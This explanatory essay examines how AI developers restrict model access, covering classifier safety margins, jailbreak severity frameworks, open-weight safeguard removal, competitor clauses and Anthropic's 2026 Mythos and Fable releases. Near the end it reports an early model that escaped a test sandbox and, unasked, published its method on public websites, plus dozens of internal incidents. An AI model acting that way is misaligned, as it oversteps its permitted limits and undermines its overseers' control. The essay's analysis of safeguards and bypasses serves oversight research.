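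Anthropic does this deliberately and calls the extra blocked requests a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It expected the larger margin to frustrate users. Blocked requests are passed to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. This presumably lowers *c*, which also favours a larger margin.

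Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits. It allows many low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. It intends to allow benign work, such as debugging and patching, but the margin also blocks some of this work by mistake.

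The invented figures below show the trade-off for a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests answered | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The wide margin cuts harmful answers by 80%, but it also blocks 15,000 more harmless requests, or 3,750 for each additional harmful one it stops. If the developer goes back to the narrow margin, residual risk rises again, but capability risk stays the same throughout.

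Users can easily mistake a change in the margin for a change in the model. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and warned that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer whose requests were refused might conclude that Fable 5 had become worse at debugging. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticizes the margin for now covering fairly clearly benign uses. It's hard to tell how serious this is, because Anthropic's announcement gives a block rate for the reported bypass but none for harmless requests.

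Improvements in other companies' models can also change which requests Anthropic blocks. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix flaws that many of those models can find. So as other models improve, Anthropic could allow requests it used to block, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

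### What a 99% block rate means

Anthropic said that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. This figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show what share of all attacks the safeguards stop.

Suppose people make 10,000 harmful attempts, and 2% of them use the reported technique. That technique always worked before the update, while other methods work 10% of the time. These numbers are invented.

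| Method | Attempts | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported technique | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| All other methods | 9,800 | 980 | 980 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,180 | 982 |

The overall success rate falls from 11.8% to 9.8%, or by about two points. In general,

*fall in overall success = w × s × b*

where *w* is the technique's share of harmful attempts, *s* is how often it used to work and *b* is the share of formerly successful attempts that the update now blocks. With *w* at 2%, the fall can't exceed two points however good the update is. If the technique had worked only half the time, the fall would be one point. Some of the people whom the update stops will also switch to another method, which makes the fall smaller still.

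The same formula can also give a patch a large estimated benefit. If someone had posted the technique online and 60% of attackers had adopted it, blocking it would have cut overall success by up to 59 percentage points. The formula leaves out any unreported related techniques that the update may also stop. To judge the effect on residual risk, a reader needs the success rate across a broad set of attacks before and after the update, and a rough idea of how attackers divide their attempts among those attacks.

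### Rating how serious a bypass is

The value of blocking a technique also depends on what it let attackers do. Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses, which work only on requests within the safety margin or sometimes on ambiguous ones, from narrow harmful bypasses and universal ones. It considered every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor. At the same time, it proposed four criteria for scoring severity, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

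| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained | Widely available tools can do the same | The bypass significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow purpose | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

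Under a fuller draft from Anthropic, assessors add up the four scores and convert the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. If the bypass adds no capability, they assign level 0 and stop scoring. They may raise the calculated level, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

Two of these scores can change without any change in the model or its safeguards. The discovery score goes up if a researcher publishes a technique they had kept confidential. The capability score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

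The moving baseline is a reasonable way to decide which bypass to fix first. But as with any marginal comparison, if several companies' models can be made to do the same task, each company can score its own bypass at zero. When Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had exposed nothing unique, it listed weaker models that could find the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7. Kimi is the most persuasive comparison because no company can cut off an attacker who has downloaded it.

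Anthropic also has an obvious interest in how the industry grades bypasses of its products. Techzine accuses it of trying to set the rules for everyone, though it agrees that this bypass was minor at most. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* is more favorable and tells practitioners to pay close attention to the proposal. It compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

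In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include Anthropic and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with almost the same criteria. The framework scores each criterion from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* in Tom's Hardware, the forum treats capability gain as the most important score and also uses a moving baseline. Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the new one. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. For now, two companies that call a bypass "minor" may mean different things.

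### When the weights are public

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't block requests or close accounts, and its fix for a flaw only helps people who install it. Tse and colleagues point out that publishing the weights can't be undone, while a developer that keeps them private can still publish them later.

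The refusals trained into the model remain, but users can remove them with a little further training. Few people need the skill, because one team can strip the safeguards and share the result. Residual risk therefore depends on how well the safeguards resist tampering, and it approaches capability risk when they are easy to remove. Testing the model as published would miss this. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack the weights before release and measure the strongest version that a well-resourced group could produce. They cite evidence that the safeguarded and stripped versions differ more in dangerous capability as models get larger.

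Removing hazardous material from the training data is one of the more durable defences, since nobody can reactivate something the model never learned. However, users can still supply the missing information themselves. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering was effective and selective in open models that work with proteins, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further.

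An open release can also make bypasses of closed models less serious, because attackers can use the open model instead. The institute found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A bypass that unlocks a closed model's hacking ability may therefore be of little extra use to well-equipped attackers within a year, even if the developer never fixes it.

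Developers of open models can still stage a release. Z.AI, which wrote the framework with Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could have tightened the safeguards or withdrawn the model. Afterwards, any new restriction would apply only to people using the model through a service Z.AI controls.

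## Weighing commercial and political explanations

Even when tests show that a model is dangerous, the developer may have restricted it for another reason, such as having too few computers to serve everyone or being ordered to by a government. Outsiders can't observe the developer's motives directly, but different motives usually lead to different restrictions, which end at different times. An outsider can write down what each motive would lead the developer to do, then compare that with what it does.

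### What each explanation predicts

| Reason | What the company would restrict | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Particular subjects, such as hacking or virology, and customers it can't vet | Better safeguards, or patches for the flaws the model can exploit |
| Scarce computing capacity | All heavy use, whatever the subject | New data centres or a version that is cheaper to run |
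| Price | Customers who won't pay for the top tier | Payment, or a cheaper rival |
| A competitor's launch | Whatever it isn't ready to sell yet | The rival's release, even without new test results |
| Liability | Uses likely to lead to lawsuits | A court ruling, a new law, or contracts that shift the liability to customers |
| Government order | Users of a certain nationality, location or employer | A new order or a licence, even if no safeguard has changed |
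| Investors | Whatever might alarm them during a funding round or share sale | The end of the round or sale |
| Publicity | Public access, while the company advertises how powerful the model is | A product launch, or fading attention |

Misuse risk and scarce computing capacity are easy to confuse because either can lead a company to limit a model to a few customers. The requests it restricts can help distinguish them. A company worried only about misuse would refuse to write a short piece of attack code, which takes very little computing, but would allow a harmless mathematics problem that can take hours of computing. A company short only of capacity would do the reverse. Observers have suggested both cost and publicity as the real reason Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

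A government order is usually easier to identify. An export-control order, such as the one that affected Anthropic's models in 2026, can require a developer to turn away a careful customer in one country while a careless customer in another keeps access. A developer rarely has a technical reason to do that.

Liability can make a company slow to loosen its safeguards. Williams and colleagues point out that a company which recognises a risk, adds protections and later weakens them because of a competitor would struggle to convince a court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. A company that mainly fears lawsuits may keep a restriction long after the danger has fallen. It might, for example, still block requests about flaws that everyone has patched, which a company mainly worried about misuse would have no reason to do.

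Explanations that cite investors or publicity are the hardest to test because they fit almost any decision. Investors might want a wide release that brings in revenue, or a narrow one that avoids a scandal. If an explanation would have fitted the opposite decision equally well, the decision is no evidence for it. A critic can make such an explanation testable by making a specific prediction, such as that the restriction will end within a month of the funding round. Anthropic made its November declaration about automated AI research in a filing for a share sale. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding up, but exaggerating in such a filing is legally risky, so the choice of document is only weak evidence that the declaration was meant to impress them.

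A commercial benefit doesn't show that a safety reason is false. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and can protect a company's name after an incident. A company could want that reputation whether or not it cares about safety.

### Three checks

Timing is the easiest thing to check. The outsider compares the date of the decision with the dates of test results, bypasses, patches, rival launches, funding rounds and government orders. If misuse risk was the reason for the restriction, a worrying test result or a new bypass should come shortly before it, and a patch or better classifier should come shortly before the company lifts it. The date testers obtained a result matters more than the date of the system card, because the company chooses when to publish.

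A rival's launch will often come shortly before a company's decision by coincidence. Suppose rivals make an important launch every ten days on average, at random times. The chance that at least one falls in the week before any given decision is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. Even if a company reacting to rivals always did so within a week, finding such a launch would only double the odds that the company was reacting. An event that happens once a year is much better evidence when it comes just before the decision.

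It also helps to compare the company with others that have similar models, since they face much the same capability risk. If one restricts its model while the rest release theirs, the reason is probably particular to that company. It may be short of computing capacity, or it may judge the same danger more cautiously. If all the American companies impose restrictions in the same week and the Chinese ones don't, an American government order may well be the reason. New evidence of a shared danger could also make several companies act at once, but it would give the Chinese companies a reason to act too.

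This comparison works only if the models are similar, and outsiders often don't know whether they are. Comparing one company's models can help. If the company restricts a large, expensive model but sells a small one to everybody, and the two do equally well on hacking tests, capacity or price explains the restriction better than concern about misuse does.

Finally, a reader can check whether the developer said in advance what would change its assessment, which leaves it less room to find a reason afterwards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. But the rating also depends on an overall judgement by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has similar "alert thresholds". If a model reaches one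 while its abilities are still far from the dangerous level, the company may move the threshold.

Anthropic gives outsiders less to check. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. That is a reasonable scientific argument, but without prespecified tests, outsiders have a harder time telling whether the company adjusted its standard to suit the decision.

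A company can also name a condition for ending a particular restriction. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that work with its Astra model would stay paused until the company had moved it to systems that met a new security bar. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had also paused certain workloads that could run code or reach the internet. A company worried about what its models might do on their own would pause those workloads, while one short of computing capacity would pause the workloads that used the most of it. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, which fits both explanations. OpenAI set the security bar and judged when its systems met it, so outsiders can confirm that the condition existed but can hardly confirm that OpenAI kept to it.

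### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much several observations should change the odds between two explanations. In an invented example, a company offers its new model to only a few customers and cites misuse as the reason. An outsider thinks scarce capacity is an equally likely reason, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The outsider then estimates how probable each observation would be under each explanation.

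| Observation | If misuse risk is the reason | If scarce capacity is the reason | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a few large organisations get access | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| The model refuses to write attack code, even for them | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |

*new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio = 1 × (0.8 / 0.6) × (0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 9.3*

The odds are now about 9 to 1 in favour of misuse risk, a probability of about 90%. The short customer list contributes little because a company short of capacity would probably have one, just as a company worried about misuse very probably would. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in favour of scarce capacity would end at about 3 to 1 in favour of misuse risk.

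All of these probabilities are guesses, and the result depends most on the smallest one. If a company short of capacity had a 0.2 chance of refusing attack code instead of 0.1, the final odds would be 4.7 to 1. Trying several plausible values is therefore better than reporting a single result. The calculation is most useful for showing which observation matters enough to investigate further.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent under each explanation, which may not be true. A company that is short of capacity but wants to appear cautious might adopt both a short customer list and strict refusals. If 30% of companies that were short of capacity and had a short customer list also refused attack code, the second ratio would fall from 7 to 2.3 and the final odds would fall to about 3 to 1.

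Counting the same fact twice causes a larger error. Suppose two newspapers report the refusals, both relying on the company's statement. If the outsider treats the second article as a new observation and multiplies by 7 again, the odds rise to 65 to 1, although the article added no information.

### When both reasons are true

A company can be worried about misuse and short of computers at the same time. The calculation above excludes this possibility, so the table adds it as a third explanation and gives all three the same starting probability.

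| Reason | Few customers | Refuses attack code | Both observations | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk only | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 45% |
| Scarce capacity only | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 5% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 50% |

The evidence still suggests a 95% chance that misuse risk played a part and a 55% chance that capacity did too. The refusals are strong evidence that capacity wasn't the only reason, but they aren't evidence against it being a second reason.

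To find out whether a shortage of capacity was also a reason, the outsider needs an observation that separates "misuse risk only" from "both", such as a limit on long but harmless jobs. If the chance of such a limit is 0.1 when misuse risk is the only reason and 0.8 whenever capacity is short, finding one raises the probability of "both" to 83%.

The two reasons can also be connected. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. If a company monitored all customer use this way, computers that could serve 1.2 million people without monitoring would serve only 1 million. The safeguard would then create a shortage, and the company could truthfully give either safety or capacity as its reason for limiting access.

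Knowing that a company had both commercial and political reasons for a restriction doesn't show which was decisive. Either might have been enough alone, or the company might have acted only because it had both. The best evidence comes when one reason disappears. If new data centres open and the company keeps the restriction, limited computing capacity wasn't the only reason for it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

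OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, shows how hard it can be to separate these reasons even afterwards. In February 2019 the company announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version. It said people might use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or send spam, and that it would discuss the policy again in six months. It published larger versions in May and August, and in November it published the same full model it had withheld in February, so only the release policy had changed.

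Computing capacity and price explain little here, because OpenAI gave the model away for people to run on their own computers. A desire for publicity or investment is harder to dismiss. Critics accused the company of seeking attention, and it announced a for-profit arm in March and a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. But a company that only wanted attention would have had little need to release the model in stages and work with outside researchers on misuse and detection. The timing also fits more than one explanation, because two recent graduates published their own replica of the full model in August, and withholding the original then did less for either safety or publicity.

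In November OpenAI reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's, and that its detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. Outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

The lack of recorded misuse doesn't show that the original worry was a pretence. For most of the year people had only weaker versions of the model, and OpenAI could see little of what they did with them. Precautions against an uncertain danger will also often turn out to have been unnecessary. A better criticism is that OpenAI said when it would review its policy but not what findings would lead it to release the full model, so outsiders couldn't check the November decision against a standard set in February.

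### Competitors in the rules

A company's own rules sometimes provide for competition, so outsiders don't have to infer that it matters. Williams and colleagues at GovAI found in October 2025 that at least six of thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

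Under a clause dating from April 2025, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also says in the framework that it will share information to show that its safeguards remain more protective.

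Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Their summary omits most of the conditions. The critics they quote saw the clause as a sign of a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that "what really governs their decisions is competitive pressure".

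OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax safeguards after a rival's unsafe release is, by itself, weak evidence that only competition governs its policy. A company governed only by competition would want such a clause, but it would have little reason to promise a public announcement each time it used it. A company worried about pointless safeguards might write the same text. OpenAI's behaviour after such a release would be much better evidence.

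In October 2024, Anthropic made it much easier to loosen its own restrictions. According to Williams and colleagues, the 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with government authorities. Under the later policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

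The February 2026 rewrite dropped the old commitment to pause and made the comparison with competitors part of the policy's basic reasoning. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The July version lists three situations in which competitors affect what Anthropic must do.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
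|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
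| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments can only make Anthropic more careful, but the first two depend on evidence about competitors that it may never have. If one competitor has such a model and weak safeguards, neither commitment requires a delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

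Google DeepMind's clause shows why a deleted sentence needs checking against the rest of the text. Williams and colleagues report that version 2.0 of the company's framework, from February 2025, added a line saying that the company might not follow its own protocols unless other developers did something similar. The company removed this line in September 2025. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) also introduced a more specific comparison. When deciding whether a release is acceptable, the company now considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The main text of version 2.0, as reproduced in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), has no such comparison in its rules for safeguards on a release. Google DeepMind kept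 the new comparison in April 2026.

The company also changed when it might lower the recommended security for a model's weights. In February 2025 the example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In September it was a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security. Only the first comparison requires some evidence that the other models have been harmless. Competitors became more important to the framework in these two places, though someone who noticed only the deleted line could easily conclude the opposite.

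Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model is Critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's could therefore fall below the Critical threshold without any change in its abilities. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

### Does matching a rival leave risk unchanged?

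OpenAI and Anthropic have justified these clauses in similar ways, arguing that strict safeguards on one more model prevent little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI says in its framework that a rival's unsafe release would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk, and Anthropic called the added risk "small" in its May 2025 policy. None of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, but Williams and colleagues think companies may also be concerned about it, since safeguards take time and money.

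One critique divides the companies' argument into three steps and finds problems with each. A company must first establish that the rival's model has passed a dangerous threshold. This is difficult even for its own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, and a rival's published scores may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. If the company overestimates the rival's model, it lowers its safeguards without good reason.

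The developer must then show that its rival's safeguards are weaker. This is hard because developers keep some safeguards secret, and outside testing may not reveal them all. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

The last step is to show that lowering the safeguards would leave total risk about the same. For misuse, this requires attackers to know about the rival's model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a popular model and only 400 of them know that a rival's model would help them. If the developer of the popular model removes its safeguards, the model helps 600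 people who would otherwise have got no help.

The argument is even weaker for other kinds of harm. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms its own users as well. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

Errors in the three steps also compound. If a company has an independent 80% chance of being right at each step, it has only a 51% chance of being right at all three (0.8³). Williams and colleagues expect competitive pressure to bias the errors towards lower safeguards. They also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

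The critique is strong, but it applies less to open-weight rivals. Anyone can test an open model and its safeguards, so the first two steps become much easier. The third step remains, because not every attacker can run the open model. A company that invokes such a clause because of a closed rival should have to provide much more evidence.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase protects people better, provided OpenAI says what it counts as a meaningful increase.

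### Has a company used such a clause?

No company appears to have announced lowering its safeguards under one of these clauses. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which others race ahead without strong safeguards while a careful developer pauses, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI tied the release of Astra to stronger safeguards.

Competitors may have influenced OpenAI's release decisions even without an announcement. Under OpenAI's framework, when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it must also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is part of an ordinary review, and the four conditions, including the public acknowledgement, don't apply. A rival's release could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without formally lowering its requirements. Google DeepMind likewise considers competitors'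 models as one factor among several when it decides whether a release is acceptable.

If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risks from competitors' models. An outsider can look in the Risk Report for that acknowledgement and for the analysis of competitors that must accompany it. However, Anthropic itself decides whether the comparison played a major role.

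## Claude Mythos and Fable: four access decisions in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Three days later it shut off both in response to a US government order, and by 1 July it had begun to restore them. The table shows what had changed at each decision since the previous one. The April column compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model until then.

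| Entry | 7 April | 9 June | 12 June | 30 June and 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Much better at hacking | Modestly better at hacking, more worrying in biology | No change | No change |
| Safeguards | Monitoring for hacking, without blocking | Fable 5: new classifiers that block. Mythos 5: some of these lifted | No change for hacking | New classifier for Fable 5 |
| Access | About 50 organisations | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: vetted partners | Nobody | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: some US organisations |
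| Rules | February rewrite, with no threshold for hacking | New wording for novel biological weapons | US export controls | Export controls withdrawn |
| Outside world | Over 99% of the flaws the model found still unpatched | Two months of work by defenders | The government learns of a bypass | Officials and Amazon review the bypass with Anthropic |

### April: Mythos Preview for defenders only

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing so that defenders could use Mythos Preview to fix their software before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Classifiers monitored their requests but didn't block any, because defenders need to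 do much of what attackers do. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers.

Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as its reason for restricting the release. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) says that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of Anthropic's main reasons. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) had already presented most of the evidence. The CyberGym scores below come from Anthropic's system card.

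| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce known flaws from a description (1,507 tasks) | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147: turn known flaws into working exploits | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes |
| OSS-Fuzz: take full control of open-source programs (about 7,000 starting points) | 0 | 10 |

The apparent ninetyfold improvement in the Firefox result overstates the change. The two successes for Opus 4.6 came from an earlier experiment, which Anthropic later turned into a formal test of 250 trials. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes in that test relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences. When Anthropic removed the two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview was still well ahead. In all, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

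OSS-Fuzz gives a cleaner comparison because each model had one run at each starting point. If the models were equally good, each of the ten takeovers would have been equally likely to come from either, and the chance that all ten came from Mythos Preview would be about 0.1% (1 / 2^10).

Outside tests also point to an increase in capability. In the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that Opus 4.6 never completed. But in other outside tests that Anthropic summarises, Mythos Preview failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

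Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was harder to check. Software companies had fixed fewer than 1% of them by April, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the documents that describe the flaws. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recompute its code and confirm that the company had that exact text in April, though not that the flaw is serious.

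Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. On that basis, Anthropic's researchers expected over a thousand critical flaws. But they sent the contractors the most severe-looking reports first, so the remaining ones may be less reliable.

### Low catastrophic risk, and a restriction anyway

In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". This conclusion covered known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not hacking, so it did not contradict the decision to withhold the model. Anthropic added in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

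The policy also uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The company's separate compliance framework has a much lower threshold, and its definition includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore cause great damage without posing a catastrophic risk in the policy's sense. Anthropic puts the cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year. If a widely available model raised that by a hypothetical 1%, the extra loss would be $5 billion a year, which seems reason enough to hold back a product.

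The footnote also makes the February rewrite of the policy an unlikely explanation. The old version had no threshold for hacking either, so it would not have required the restriction. Biology was also not the reason, because Anthropic expected the risk from novel weapons to stay low even if it released Mythos Preview to everyone.

No rule required the restriction, so Anthropic could have ended it without breaking one. Outsiders therefore have to judge the restriction by the evidence about hacking and by how well other motives explain it.

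### Was the model too expensive to serve?

After an initial period, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, two and a half times what Anthropic charged for Fable 5 in June. The company also promised up to $100 million in free usage, or up to about $2 million each if split evenly among about 50 organisations. So Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve a few heavy users, but this doesn't show that it could have served millions of people.

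The June releases are a better test of whether serving costs explain restricted access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, so they should cost about the same to run. Cost therefore can't explain why Anthropic sold one to everybody and restricted the other. Anthropic did the same in September, when Fable 5.1 was generally available at the same base price as Fable 5 while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

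Anthropic also had limited capacity in June, and dealt with it differently. It said in its launch announcement that Fable 5 would leave its subscription plans on 23 June and return when capacity allowed. In the meantime, subscribers would have to pay for their usage of the model, whatever the subject, which is how a company short of computing capacity would be expected to ration it.

All this makes it likely that concern about hacking was a real reason for the April restriction, but it doesn't show that hacking was the only concern. Anthropic might have been unable to serve Mythos Preview to everyone even if the model had been harmless. The timing of the general release fits both explanations, because the price fell by 60% and the safeguards improved between April and June.

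### Publicity and smaller models

The restriction also brought Anthropic attention, which the company had reasons to want. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported in June that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing. A company interested only in publicity could have exaggerated its model's abilities, but outside tests show a large improvement, so publicity is a poor explanation for the results. It may have affected how dramatically Anthropic announced the model, and nobody outside the company can rule it out as an additional motive for the restriction.

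A more technical objection is that smaller, cheaper models might find the same flaws. If they could, withholding Mythos Preview would protect people much less. But whether a smaller model finds the flaws in a test depends on how much help the tester gives it.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a computer remotely. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Someone who already knows where the flaw is can skip this search and give a small model the right piece of code. If the small model then explains the flaw correctly, that shows it can recognise the flaw, but not that it could have found it or built an attack around it.

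A fair attempt would give the smaller model the whole project under the same conditions and count its false alarms. Under those conditions, Anthropic's researchers had a model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned a different file to each run. Part of the success may therefore come from a procedure that anyone could use with a cheaper model. The OSS-Fuzz test shows that Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's own earlier models, but it doesn't include other companies' models. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which suggests that the lead over competitors may have been fairly short.

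### The model inside Anthropic

Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February. The company was worried enough to test the model's behaviour for 24 hours first, which it had never done before an internal release.

The review didn't catch everything, and Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In a separate test, researchers told an early version to try to escape from a sandbox and contact the person running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

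Anthropic describes the final version as its best-behaved model so far, but also as the one that probably poses the greatest misalignment risk. Both can be true. If a model misbehaves half as often per task, but staff give it four times as many tasks without supervision, the number of incidents doubles. A more capable model can also do more damage each time it misbehaves. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

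Readers can therefore be highly confident that the April decision followed a real rise in capability risk from hacking. Residual risk for the public probably rose only a little because so few organisations had access, although someone could still steal the model or misuse a partner's account. Concern about misuse was likely one reason for the restriction, but how much cost and publicity mattered is unclear.

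### 9 June: the same model with and without safeguards

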